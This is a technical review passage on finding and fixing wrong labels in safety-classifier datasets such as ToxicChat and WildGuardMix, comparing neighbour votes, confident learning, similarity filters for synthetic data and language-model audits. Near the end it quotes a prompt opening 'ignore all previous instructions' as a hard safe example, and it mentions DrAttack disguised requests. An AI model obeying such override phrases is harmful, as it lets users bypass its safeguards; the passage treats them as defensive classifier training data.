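Averaging over training helps because models tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes earlier work that found this pattern, and notes that most research on noisy labels uses images. A correct label usually agrees with the labels of many similar examples, so the model can learn it as part of a general rule, but the model has to memorize an isolated error. An embedding taken early in training may therefore capture the rule without the error.

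Early stopping takes almost no extra compute, but someone has to choose when to stop. That normally requires a validation set, which ToxicChat lacks, and the labels in that set should ideally be clean. A model may also learn rare harms as late as it learns label errors, so an embedding from early in training may not yet separate those harms from harmless messages.

#### Reweighting a pretrained embedding

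Another option is to keep the pretrained embedding but change the weight given to each of its numbers. *Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022) gives a small example. One text has the embedding (1, 0, 1), another has (0, 1, 0), and a third, whose class is unknown, has (0.8, 1, 0.7). By ordinary cosine similarity, the third text is closer to the first (0.73) than to the second (0.69). If the last number mostly reflects something irrelevant and gets a tenth of the weight, the similarities become 0.64 and 0.77, so the third text is now closer to the second.

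The method first transforms the embeddings so that their dimensions are uncorrelated. It then measures how much information each dimension carries about the recorded labels and gives more weight to the more informative ones. Wrong labels add noise to this measurement, but the paper proves that one version of it still ranks the dimensions correctly if errors depend only on the true class and the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

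The researchers tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of about 160,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, using embeddings from a pretrained BERT. They added label errors and then estimated the noise transition matrix. The figures below show how far the two estimated error rates were from the intended ones, on average, in percentage points:

| Average error rate added | Ordinary cosine similarity | Reweighted (two versions) | Methods that train a classifier (two) |
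|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.3 | 9.8–10.0 | 20.2–20.9 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 7.5–7.7 | 16.4–17.1 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8–1.0 | 6.8–7.2 |

Reweighting helped at every noise level, and both neighbour-based approaches did better than training a classifier on the noisy labels. But at the lowest noise level, which is closest to real safety data, even the reweighted estimate was off by almost as much as the error rate. Some of that gap may come from label errors already in Jigsaw. The experiment tested only the estimated error rates, and better estimates do not guarantee that the method flags the right comments.

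Reweighting needs little compute and no fine-tuning. But the weights come from the recorded labels, so if annotators consistently mislabelled polite requests, the dimensions that track politeness would get more weight.

### What comparisons show

The most direct comparison uses photographs. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, took a single pretrained model, CLIP, and used it in three ways to find wrong labels in CIFAR-10. They ran SimiFeat, the neighbour method from the previous section, on the unchanged embeddings. They also trained a simple linear classifier on those embeddings, and separately fine-tuned the whole model with ten rounds of cross-validation, which is an out-of-fold method. The last two approaches used confident learning to pick out the errors. All scores are F1 for finding wrong labels,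 in percent:

| Type of label error | Pretrained, neighbours | Pretrained, linear classifier | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% changed at random | 96.8 | 97.1 | 76.5 |
| 30% changed to one fixed class | 89.6 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| 10% changed to the most plausible wrong class | 80.1 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| Real annotator errors (17%) | 88.4 | 86.6 | 88.1 |
| *GPU hours* | *2* | *2* | *40* |

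Fine-tuning took twenty times as much compute as the other approaches and never performed best. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the wrong labels when 60% of labels were random. Out-of-fold training doesn't prevent this, because each model still learns from the wrong labels in the folds it trains on. Fine-tuning beat plain nearest neighbours when the errors were confusions between particular classes, which is closer to what happens in safety data. The linear classifier did better than both on these errors, with a fraction of the compute. Much like reweighting, it learns which dimensions matter while leaving the embedding unchanged.

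The neighbour scores may be too optimistic for text. Without repeated runs on randomly altered images, SimiFeat's F1 was more than 6.5 points lower in every test. Cropping a photograph of a cat does not change its label, but rewording a message can change whether it is harmful.

The choice of pretrained model also matters. In the object-detection study by Sieberichs and colleagues, the five embedding models differed mainly in how many correct labels they wrongly flagged.

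Existing evidence on safety text shows how well different embeddings separate harmful from harmless examples, but not how well they expose label errors. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained the same kind of simple classifier on WildGuardMix, using input-layer embeddings from each of four language models, and tested the classifiers on ToxicChat. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, ranged from 52.8% to 66.4% across models.

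The study also compared layers within each model. Harmful and harmless prompts looked alike in the early layers, which mostly capture wording, and differed more in the later layers. A classifier that combined all the layers scored 2.6 to 12.1 points higher on ToxicChat with three of the four models, but 3.7 points lower with the fourth. Later layers are therefore worth trying as a source of pretrained embeddings, but they may not improve results.

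### Reflex-Guard and the problem of separate sources

An embedding can seem to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones when it is only separating the datasets they came from. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast filter for chatbot prompts that computes a pretrained embedding with a small model called BGE and passes it to an ordinary classifier. All 13,000 harmful training prompts come from Anthropic's red-team data, and all 13,000 harmless ones come from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for comparing chatbots. Red-team messages are parts of conversations in which people were trying to provoke a chatbot, while AlpacaEval prompts are mostly self-contained tasks, so a classifier could tell them apart by style without recognizing harm.

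The test was meant to guard against this by taking its harmful prompts from three other collections. But its harmless prompts again came from AlpacaEval, so a classifier that recognized AlpacaEval's style and flagged everything else would get a perfect score. The best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, with a precision of 95.2%. However, the scores may come from a random split of the full dataset, with red-team prompts in both the training and test data. The test set is described as 56% harmful, but the reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 51% of the prompts were harmful, which is the share in the full dataset.

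Ahmed and colleagues argue that the embeddings capture intent, because the classifier rarely flagged AlpacaEval prompts about sensitive subjects such as historical violence. But a classifier that had only learned to recognize AlpacaEval prompts would also have left those unflagged. The results on DrAttack, which hides harmful requests inside harmless-looking ones, also count against the claim. At the default threshold, the classifier flagged none of 60 such prompts. At a much lower threshold, it reportedly flagged all of them with no false alarms, but the only harmless prompts in that test were from AlpacaEval.

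One of the classifiers labelled each prompt by a vote of its five nearest neighbours. It found 86.0% of the harmful prompts, with a precision of 96.3%, so neighbours usually had the same label. This could mean only that neighbours usually come from the same dataset, not that their labels are correct. Red-team conversations include harmless messages, such as a user asking for help with an unspecified plan. If such a message is labelled harmful and its neighbours are all from the same source, they are labelled harmful too, and a cleaning method that compares neighbours' labels would miss the error.

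Fomin's results suggest this risk is common. In his collection, texts from the same dataset had an average embedding similarity of 0.635, compared with 0.545 for texts from different datasets. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from a language model's activations 89% of the time. Removing the directions that identified datasets made harm detection slightly worse, probably because those directions overlap with the ones that indicate harm.

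A similar classifier can check whether an embedding reflects where a prompt came from. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains one on sentence embeddings to predict whether a prompt came from the training set or the evaluation set. As a baseline, it also tries to tell two halves of the training set apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance. Before cleaning, a team could run this test on harmless prompts from two sources. Since both groups have the same label, an AUC well above 0.50 would mean that the embedding reflects the source, though a difference in topics could be part of the reason. Reflex-Guard's training data does not allow this test because each label has only one source. The best fix would be to add harmless prompts from the red-team data and harmful ones written in the style of AlpacaEval.

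### Checking the neighbours before cleaning

The surest way to choose an embedding is to measure how often neighbours share a true class in the data that needs cleaning. This takes a few hundred hand-made labels:

1. Pick about 30 messages from each harm category, and a similar number of harmless messages on the same topics.
2. Remove duplicates, then find each message's two nearest neighbours in the full dataset.
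3. Have someone label the messages and their neighbours under the dataset's policy, without seeing the recorded labels.
4. For each category, calculate how often the neighbours have the same true label as the message.

Each category needs at most 90 labels, so four harm categories and one harmless group need at most 450. The neighbours have to come from the full dataset, because in a random sample of 300 messages out of 10,000, the closest match would usually be much further away and agreement would look worse than it is. The matrix estimate relies on the two nearest neighbours. SimiFeat's vote uses ten, so a few of the more distant ones are worth labelling as well.

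An average agreement rate across all messages would be misleading. If 90% of messages are safe, a safe message would agree with about 90% of randomly chosen neighbours, so a rate of 90% for safe messages is no better than chance. The rates for each harm category are more informative. If fewer than half of the neighbours of requests about stalking are harmful, a vote will tend to flag correct labels in that category, and people should read those examples instead. Thirty messages give only a rough estimate. If 21 of the 30 have a harmful nearest neighbour, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%.

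The same check can compare several embeddings, but someone has to label the new neighbours that each one finds. If an embedding is fine-tuned, it should be out of fold, meaning that each example is embedded by a model that wasn't trained on it. Otherwise the model may have memorized the recorded labels, and because most of those are correct, neighbours will agree very often even if the embedding hides every error. To test for this directly, a team can change some labels it knows are correct, fine-tune on the altered data, and count how many of the changed labels the method flags. Random changes are easier to find than most real mistakes, so an embedding that fails this test is unlikely to do better on the real ones.

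Hand-made labels are also useful for choosing settings such as the number of neighbours. *LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a neighbour-based method for finding wrong image captions, reports that a few hundred examples with known errors may be enough to tune the method. Fixed settings, which need no such examples, worked nearly as well. A small team would therefore probably get more from using its labels to check whether the embedding groups harmful messages together than from tuning the settings.

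## Keeping generated examples that resemble real requests

A language model can write a million training examples cheaply, but many may look nothing like what people type into a chatbot. Developers can discard generated examples whose embeddings lie far from those of real requests. Unlike the methods in the previous two sections, which detect wrong labels, this filter mainly detects unrealistic texts.

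Adding too many synthetic examples can make a classifier worse. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes an early moderation classifier at OpenAI. The team generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones, labelled each according to the prompt used to generate it, and found that adding them to the training data hurt performance.

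Ilin and colleagues had a similar problem with ToxicChat. They trained a classifier with 300 million parameters on increasing amounts of synthetic data:

| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuardMix F1 | WildGuardMix AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 synthetic | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 200,000 synthetic | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
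| 500,000 synthetic | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 1 million synthetic | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The first 100,000 generated examples improved F1 on ToxicChat, but it fell with every increase after that. On WildGuardMix, the largest set gave the best F1. One possible reason is that the generated requests resembled WildGuardMix more than they resembled the messages people sent to Vicuna. A fifth of the million examples were paraphrases of existing requests, and the generator wrote the rest from prompts.

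### How the filter works

Ilin and colleagues then filtered the synthetic requests made from ToxicChat:

1. Compute an embedding for each synthetic request and for a small set of real validation requests.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between each synthetic request and the real ones.
3. Keep the synthetic requests that score at least 0.60.
4. Train the classifier on those.

The embeddings come from a small DeBERTa encoder that Lee, Seong and colleagues had already fine-tuned to detect harmful requests (*HarmAug*, 2024). Ilin and colleagues based the 0.60 cut-off on a histogram of similarities, and judged most of the examples between 0.60 and 1 to be of high quality.

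### Two rules for measuring similarity

The paper gives two versions of step 2. In the written instructions, the filter compares each synthetic request with the average embedding of the real examples in its class. In the formula, it uses the similarity to the single nearest real example. Ilin and colleagues do not say which version produced their results. The work they cite for the method is about summarizing documents, so it is unlikely to show which one they used.

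The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose there are three real harmful requests, about weapons, fraud and stalking, and their embeddings are at right angles:

- weapons: (1, 0, 0)
- fraud: (0, 1, 0)
- stalking: (0, 0, 1)

Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has length 0.577. If the generator produces an exact copy of the weapons request, the copy's similarity to the average is (1/3) / 0.577 = 0.577, so the filter discards it. The other rule keeps the copy because its similarity to the nearest real example is 1.0.

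A vague request such as "Help me do something terrible to someone" might be equally close to all three real requests, with an embedding of (1, 1, 1). It scores 1.0 against their average but only 0.577 against its nearest neighbour. The average rule would therefore keep the vague request and discard the copy of a real one.

Real embeddings are rarely at right angles, which makes the problem milder. If there are n equally common kinds of harm, and any two kinds have a similarity of c, an exact copy of a real example scores √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n) against the average. The copy passes if c is at least 0.04 with three kinds of harm, or at least 0.29 with ten.

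Generated examples of rare harms score lower when they are compared with the average embedding of the real examples. If eight of ten real examples are about weapons, one is about fraud and one is about stalking, and the embeddings for the three topics are at right angles to each other, a copy of a weapons request has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the average. A copy of the stalking request has a similarity of 0.12.

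Fine-tuning probably helps here, because it tends to move all harmful requests closer together. But a synthetic request can then score highly just because it is harmful, even if no user would ever write it.

#### Mislabelled examples can pass

Another problem with the nearest-example formula is that it searches all the real examples, whatever their class. Suppose a generator is asked for a safe request but writes one about secretly reading an ex-partner's email, and the software labels it safe. If the request's similarity is 0.9 to a real harmful request and 0.3 to the nearest safe one, the formula keeps it with the wrong label.

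Comparing the request only with real safe examples would remove it. The written instructions call for comparisons within each class, and the code may have done this too. Even then, a mislabelled request can pass if a safe request has very similar wording, as with the two questions about picking locks. A stricter rule would also require the nearest example of the same class to be closer than the nearest example of the other class. But this would discard some correctly labelled borderline requests, which are often the most useful for training.

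### Choosing the cut-off

How strict a similarity threshold of 0.60 is depends on the embedding model. In Fomin's collection of prompts, texts from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.545. With that embedding, almost any text would probably score above 0.60 against the closest of a few hundred real examples, so the filter would remove very little.

*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) gives an example of calibrating a similarity cut-off. The researchers wanted to remove synthetic images that were nearly copies of real ones, so they checked which pairs of real photographs showed the same lesion. Only 0.7% of the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90 did, so a score of 0.90 was weak evidence of a near-copy. The average real image had a neighbour about that similar.

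A team filtering generated examples could hold back some real requests and measure how similar each one is to the remaining real requests in its class. It could then choose a similarity cut-off that 95% of the held-back requests would pass. It should also calculate the pass rate for each type of harm, because the 5% that fail could include every example of a rare type.

Some developers instead remove examples that are too similar. *AprielGuard* (2025), which trained a safety classifier partly on generated text, removed any record with a similarity above 0.7 to an existing one. A generated request that scores 0.8 against a real request would count as realistic under the first standard but redundant under this one, although the scores may not be comparable because the two projects used different embedding models. Developers can combine the two filters by setting a minimum similarity to real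 requests and a maximum similarity among the generated ones.

### The result on ToxicChat

Training on the filtered examples gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPR of 0.79 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the million unfiltered examples. Ilin and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the filter, but other explanations are possible.

#### A smaller training set

The 100,000 unfiltered examples already scored 0.59 and 0.67. Cutting the data from a million examples to 100,000 without any filter therefore raised AUPR by 0.10, almost half of the 0.23 improvement. The cut also accounts for about a sixth of the improvement in F1.

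Ilin and colleagues do not report how many examples passed the filter, or how a random subset of the same size performed. That subset should also have the same proportion of harmful examples, because changing the proportion could itself affect F1. Half of the million generated examples are meant to be harmful, compared with about 13% of the usual ToxicChat test set. If the filter removed more harmful examples than harmless ones, the classifier might flag fewer messages, which could improve F1. This can't fully explain the improvement, because AUPR also rose, and it does not depend on a threshold.

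#### Knowledge from the embedding model

The filter may also pass on what the DeBERTa model had already learned. Lee and colleagues trained that model on WildGuardMix and on generated requests labeled by Llama-Guard-3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters. They did not train it on ToxicChat, but it scored an F1 of 0.63 and an AUPR of 0.76 there, well above the scores of the classifier trained on a million unfiltered examples.

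If the filter compares examples within each class, it will tend to discard those whose labels disagree with the DeBERTa model. The new classifier then learns from labels that a better classifier has in effect checked. This is a good way to improve a classifier, but it does not show that resemblance to real requests causes the improvement. To separate the two effects, a team could keep every example whose label matches the DeBERTa model's prediction, regardless of similarity, and compare the results.

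#### A weak baseline

The unfiltered score is also low compared with other results on ToxicChat. Lin and colleagues trained roberta-base, a small encoder, on the real training half and got an F1 of 0.72. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports an F1 of 0.82 and an AUPR of 0.89 for a larger model fine-tuned on ToxicChat. The model card uses a later version of the dataset, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that training on about 5,000 real requests works roughly as well as training on the filtered synthetic set, and perhaps better.

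#### Possible leakage from the test set

It is unclear where the real validation examples came from. Ilin and colleagues refer to the "original validation datasets of ToxicChat", but ToxicChat has no validation set. They may have set aside part of the training half or used the test half under another name.

They also used ToxicChat requests as starting points for the generator, without specifying which half. They say that they wanted to avoid contaminating the evaluation sets, and there is no direct evidence that they did contaminate them. But the possibility matters because leakage could produce a large gain:

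- If both the starting points and the validation examples came from the training half, there would be little leakage, apart from any requests that appear in both halves.
- If the validation examples came from the test half, the filter would select synthetic requests on the same topics and in the same style as the test. The score would then overstate how well the classifier handles new requests.
- If the starting points came from the test half as well, the synthetic data would contain paraphrases of test requests. These would be among the closest matches to the validation examples, so the filter would keep them while discarding most of the rest.

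In the last case, the classifier would train on paraphrases of its own test examples. The unfiltered set of one million examples would contain the same paraphrases, but mixed with far more unrelated text, so the baseline would benefit less from them. This leakage could therefore widen the gap between the two scores, even though both classifiers used the same generated data.

Rerunning the experiment with all the real examples taken from the training half would settle the matter. Testing the filtered classifier on other datasets would also be useful, because the paper reports its score only for ToxicChat, and a filter that selects for ToxicChat's style could remove examples that help on WildGuardMix.

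### Comparisons with random selection

The closest test on text is Schindler and Ruz (2026), *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*. They gave a language model 10, 25 or 50 real examples per class, generated three times as many new ones as they needed, and kept those nearest to the real examples. One of their datasets covered hate speech.

The main comparison was between the filter and SMOTE, an older method that creates new embeddings by interpolating between real ones. The best version of the filter, which also gave closer examples more weight in training, beat SMOTE by 4.9 points of macro-F1 with 10 real examples per class, 2.2 points with 25 and 0.8 points with 50. ToxicChat's training half has about 360 toxic requests, so these results suggest that a filter would add little there, and they give no reason to expect a gain of 22 points.

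The generated text might have beaten SMOTE by as much without filtering, so the gain over SMOTE does not show that filtering helped. In one experiment, keeping the closest half of the candidates beat SMOTE by 2.7 points, and keeping all of them beat it by 2.2. On a different task, finding names of people and places in text, unfiltered examples raised F1 by 8.4 points and filtered ones by 9.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

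A filter can also be too strict. When Schindler and Ruz required candidates to pass two tests, the filter kept mostly near-copies of existing examples, and in six of nine settings of the name-finding task it kept nothing.

Experiments on images allow a more direct comparison of the two similarity rules. Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, trained classifiers on 200 real and 800 synthetic images per class, and chose the synthetic ones in several ways. The figures are accuracy in percent, for classifiers trained from scratch:

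| Synthetic images chosen | Generators with limited variety | Mixed text-to-image generators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| At random | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Nearest to the class average | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| From clusters nearest to individual real images | 52.8 | 54.2 |
| To match the spread of the real images | 54.0 | 54.5 |

Most of these scores varied by about two points between runs, so small differences mean little. But choosing images near the class average was no better than chance when the generators lacked variety, and choosing images close to individual real ones worked better. The best method in the first column did not use closeness and was designed to match the variety of the real images. Rezaei and colleagues also proved that in a simple linear model with enough real data, a shift in the synthetic data's average does not affect the error, but a mismatch in its spread does.

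Even these gains do not always appear. In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) removed about a quarter of the synthetic images from a larger training set. With one generator, accuracy was 80.3% with all the images, 80.3% after removing a quarter at random, and 80.0% after keeping clusters near real images. For training language models, *Chasing Random* (2024) also found that selection methods often fail to beat random sampling consistently. *ICLHerd* (2026) describes both random selection and similarity between models' internal representations as strong baselines.

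#### Filtering over several rounds

Filtering can do more damage if a team repeatedly retrains its generator on the examples that passed. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that variety shrinks towards zero when each round keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, even if the original real data stays in the training set.

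Ilin and colleagues describe only one round of similarity filtering, so this result does not apply to their experiment. It would matter for a team that filtered every round of adversarial training against the same few hundred requests. Generated examples of rare harms missing from that set would gradually disappear. Comparing against a broader set of real requests should help.

### Domain-adversarial training

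Developers can train the classifier to ignore differences between data sources instead of removing unusual examples. Markov and colleagues did this because public datasets did not resemble OpenAI's own traffic. Public examples were mostly short and often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while users' prompts were usually much longer.

The method, domain-adversarial training, trains three parts together. The main network turns each text into an embedding, and a classification layer uses the embedding to predict harm. The third part, the critic, gives each embedding a score and learns to make the average scores for public and production texts as different as possible. The main network learns to minimize the classification loss on the labelled texts plus 0.01 times this difference. If the critic can't find a difference, the embeddings contain little information about where a text came from.

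The critic needs to know only the source of each text, so the team could use 100,000 production examples without labelling them for harm. The table gives AUPR on production data, without and then with the critic:

| Category | Public data only | Plus curated synthetic data | Plus labelled production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |
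| Harassment | 0.258 → 0.369 | 0.326 → 0.356 | 0.453 → 0.482 |
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |

The critic helped most when the team had no labelled production data. Adding 60,000 labelled production examples usually helped far more than the critic did. With those examples, the critic made little difference in most categories and slightly hurt performance on hate. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't learn embeddings that worked well for both sources.

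Matching the embeddings of public and production texts can also cause errors when harm is more common in one set than the other. If 20% of public texts are hateful but almost no production texts are, the two sets of embeddings can match only if some harmless production texts get embeddings like those of hateful texts. This may have contributed to the lower scores for hate, but self-harm was even rarer in production and its scores went up.

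Despite its name, domain-adversarial training differs from adversarial training because it adds no new texts that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier can perform equally well on public and production data and still miss a harmful request that someone has disguised.

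## Checking flagged examples and deciding what to do with them

When people rechecked toxicity labels flagged by the neighbour method, they judged fewer than half to be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to recheck the label, most reliably by having someone read the example. When there are too many flagged examples to read, a second automatic check can show which flags are more trustworthy.

The second check is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the neighbour method. Suppose the neighbour method flags 1,000 labels, of which 400 are wrong, and the second check flags 70% of those wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. Then 280 wrong labels and 60 correct ones have two flags, so 82% of the labels with two flags are wrong. But a second check that uses the same embedding may make mistakes on the same texts. If it flags half of the correct labels instead of 10%, then 280 wrong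 labels and 300 correct ones have two flags. Only 48% of the labels with two flags are then wrong, compared with 40% of the original 1,000.

### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for labels that contradict a classifier's predictions. It works in four steps:

1. Get out-of-fold predictions for every example, from classifiers that did not train on it.
2. For each class, take all the examples with that recorded label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the class. This average is the class's threshold.
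3. Flag an example if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, only the most probable one counts.
4. Count the flags by recorded and predicted class, which gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.

Separate thresholds matter because classifiers tend to predict rare classes with lower probability. Suppose the average predicted probability of the labelled class is 0.95 for safe messages and 0.60 for harmful ones. The method flags a "safe" label if the message's probability of being harmful is at least 0.60, but it flags a "harmful" label only if the probability of being safe is at least 0.95. A message labelled harmful with a harmful probability of 0.2 is therefore not flagged, although a 50% cut-off would have flagged it.

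You and Paul (2025) point out in *Adjudicator* that confident learning needs a classifier that is fairly accurate despite having trained on the wrong labels. It also can't use information that the classifier lacks, such as the detailed rules of a policy. Like a fine-tuned embedding, the classifier can learn a consistent labelling mistake as a rule and then predict the same wrong labels. The method can also flag correct labels for rare harms, because a classifier that has seen only three examples of a harm may confidently classify a fourth as safe.

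### High training loss

Ilin and colleagues at Apple looked for wrong labels among the examples that still had a high loss at the end of a classifier's training. The loss of an example is −log(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. An example labeled safe has a loss of 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1.

With ordinary training, the losses form a large pile near zero and a long tail, and it is hard to say where the tail of suspect examples begins. Ilin and colleagues changed the training objective to make the groups easier to separate:

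J = L − H(L)

Here L is the ordinary loss and H(L) is the entropy of the losses in a batch, −Σ pₙ log pₙ. The paper does not define pₙ, but it is presumably example n's share of the batch's total loss. Entropy is then highest when all the examples have the same loss.

A batch of four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1 has a total loss of 2.4 and an entropy of 0.51, so J is 1.89. Four losses of 0.6 have the same total but an entropy of 1.39, which lowers J to 1.01. The new objective is therefore lower when the same total loss is spread more evenly. In the first batch, training on it would slightly raise the three small losses and push the large one down about 16% harder than ordinary training does.

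After training, the procedure has two steps:

1. Plot a histogram of the losses, which should show three bell-shaped groups: one for each class and one for anomalies.
2. Remove the group with the highest mean. Software can find it by fitting a mixture of three Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

The theoretical argument for three bells is weak. Ilin and colleagues rely on a Gaussian having the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, which is a fact about the histogram's shape, but the entropy in their formula measures how evenly the loss is spread across a batch. Their histogram for WildGuardMix's training data is better evidence, because it has a clearly separate third group that ordinary training did not reveal.

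A separate group of high-loss examples could include not only wrong labels but also correctly labelled examples that are hard to classify, such as disguised requests and rare harms. Ilin and colleagues report how removing the group affected the classifier's scores, but not how many of the removed labels were wrong. The automatic version also cannot identify a clean dataset, because a mixture of three Gaussians always has a component with the highest mean.

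Training until the loss converges, as instructed, gives the model time to memorize wrong labels. The mislabeled examples then have a low loss and aren't flagged. The new objective may speed up this memorization because it gives more weight to the largest losses.

The high-loss and confident-learning tests both use the probability that the classifier assigns to the recorded label. They differ mainly in whether the classifier trained on the example and in where the cut-off lies, so a label that fails both has not failed two independent tests.

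### Votes by language models

A language model can read a policy and judge a message without training on the dataset's labels, so its mistakes should differ more from those of the other methods. Ilin and colleagues asked several models to label each example safe or unsafe, state their confidence and name the type of harm. They then took a majority vote and applied these rules:

- If the vote contradicts the recorded label and the models' confidence is above a threshold, remove the example.
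- If the recorded label is unsafe and the models do not identify the example as unsafe, remove it.
- Keep everything else.

The rules keep a disputed "safe" label unless the models are confident, but remove a disputed "unsafe" label at any level of confidence. This is risky because language models often miss subtle harm. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, a model with 120 billion parameters classified 898 conversations between programmers that people had already labelled. It classified all 696 non-toxic conversations correctly but recognized only 101 of the 202 toxic ones. If this model had been used to check the labels, the rule for "unsafe" labels would have deleted half of the toxic conversations and none of the others.

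A model's stated confidence is not much help either. In the same study, a smaller model rated its confidence in each label from 0 to 10. At the best cut-off, low confidence picked out only 14% of its wrong labels.

Using a second model to find labelling errors can also fail. The researchers had another language model label the same conversations and checked the 87 on which the two models disagreed. Judging by the reported precision and recall, the first model had mislabelled about 78 conversations, and only 4 of those were among the 87. A random sample of 87 would have contained seven or eight. The two models mostly made the same mistakes, so a vote between them would have kept those mistakes.

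The wording of the question also affects how many errors a model finds. When You and Paul first asked language models whether the recorded categories of shopping products were right, the models found none of the errors, which You and Paul attribute to a tendency to agree. They had to tell the models to be sceptical and look for mismatches. The final system has an F1 of 0.99, but one of its models received the distance between the recorded category and the true one, which reveals most of the answer. Without that distance, the system found 45% of the errors. A simple precaution is to hide the recorded label and ask the model to label the text itself.

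### What each check misses

| Check | Wrong labels it tends to miss | Correct labels it tends to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | Mistakes repeated across similar texts | Rare harms, and texts that differ from their neighbours by one important detail |
| Confident learning | Mistakes common enough for a classifier to learn as a rule | Harms with too few examples to learn from |
| High training loss | The same, and isolated mistakes that the model has memorized | Disguised requests and other difficult examples |
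| Language-model vote | Disguised requests labelled safe, and mistakes that the models share with the original labeller | Subtle harm, and labels that follow an unusual policy |

The first three checks are unlikely to find a mistake that an annotator or a filter made consistently, because all three use the dataset's own labels as evidence. A language model might find it, unless a similar model wrote the labels. The best check for consistent mistakes is to have people read a random sample that includes unflagged examples.

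### Why a label can be in dispute

A disputed label is not always wrong. It may be a label error, a policy mismatch, a reasonable disagreement or just a hard example.

*GLiGuard* gives an example of a label error. One benchmark labels a question about how to "wipe out the competition and emerge victorious" as unsafe. The phrase is an ordinary figure of speech, and it is hard to think of a safety policy that would forbid the question.

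A policy mismatch can arise when a user asks for an insulting poem about a colleague and the chatbot politely refuses. The exchange is harmful under a policy that covers requests but safe under one that covers replies.

Reasonable disagreement occurs when people apply the same policy but choose different labels. Under the GitHub study's definition, dismissive language that could make a contributor feel unwelcome is toxic, but harsh but professional criticism of code is not. The review comment "This patch is a mess, did you even run it?" has elements of both, so annotators might still disagree about it even if they were more careful.

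A hard example is one that is labeled correctly but that a classifier gets wrong. One safe prompt in GLiGuard's benchmarks tells the chatbot to ignore all previous instructions and then asks it to act as an experienced marketer. The opening resembles a jailbreak attempt, so the classifier flagged it. Removing this prompt would delete the kind of example that could teach the classifier to distinguish safe prompts from similar-looking jailbreaks.

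How people review examples can make these cases easier to tell apart. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* first wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, then chose between completely safe, uncertain but probably safe, uncertain but probably harmful, and completely harmful. Writing the sentence makes them consider the user's aim even when the wording disguises it, and the two middle answers show where the policy gives no clear result. If two reviewers who can't see the recorded label both choose "completely safe" for a message labelled harmful, the label is probably wrong. If they choose the middle answers, it is probably a reasonable disagreement.

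### What audits of existing labels found

The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* disagreed with 27.5% of the WildGuardMix labels they checked. This is not an estimate of the dataset's error rate, because the researchers chose difficult prompts. They trained several classifiers on part of the data and kept only prompts to which the classifiers collectively gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these prompts were adversarial.

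The annotators also disagreed with one another. On the prompts that more than one person labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If about half of these prompts were harmful, two annotators would have disagreed on about 22% of them, not much less than the 27.5% on which the annotators disagreed with the dataset. Much of the 27.5% may therefore be reasonable disagreement.

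*CourtGuard* describes a system in which two language models argue about whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy and a third gives the verdict. The researchers tested it on 270 ToxicChat examples and reviewed cases where it contradicted the recorded label. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system's reasoning. They changed 39 labels, or 14.44% of the sample.

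The paper attributes most of these changes to differing objectives. ToxicChat labels the user's message, while CourtGuard evaluates the reply. The auditors marked some examples safe even if the request was toxic, because there was no reply and an empty reply can't cause harm. Other examples involved sexual content, which the policies treat differently. Someone training a harmful-request classifier should check these changes before copying them, because many of the original labels may be right for that task.

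The audit could also have missed errors where CourtGuard agreed with the recorded label. The auditors saw the system's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to accept it. After the label changes, CourtGuard's best F1 on the sample rose from 0.58 to 0.78. Some increase was inevitable, since the audit changed only labels that CourtGuard had disputed.

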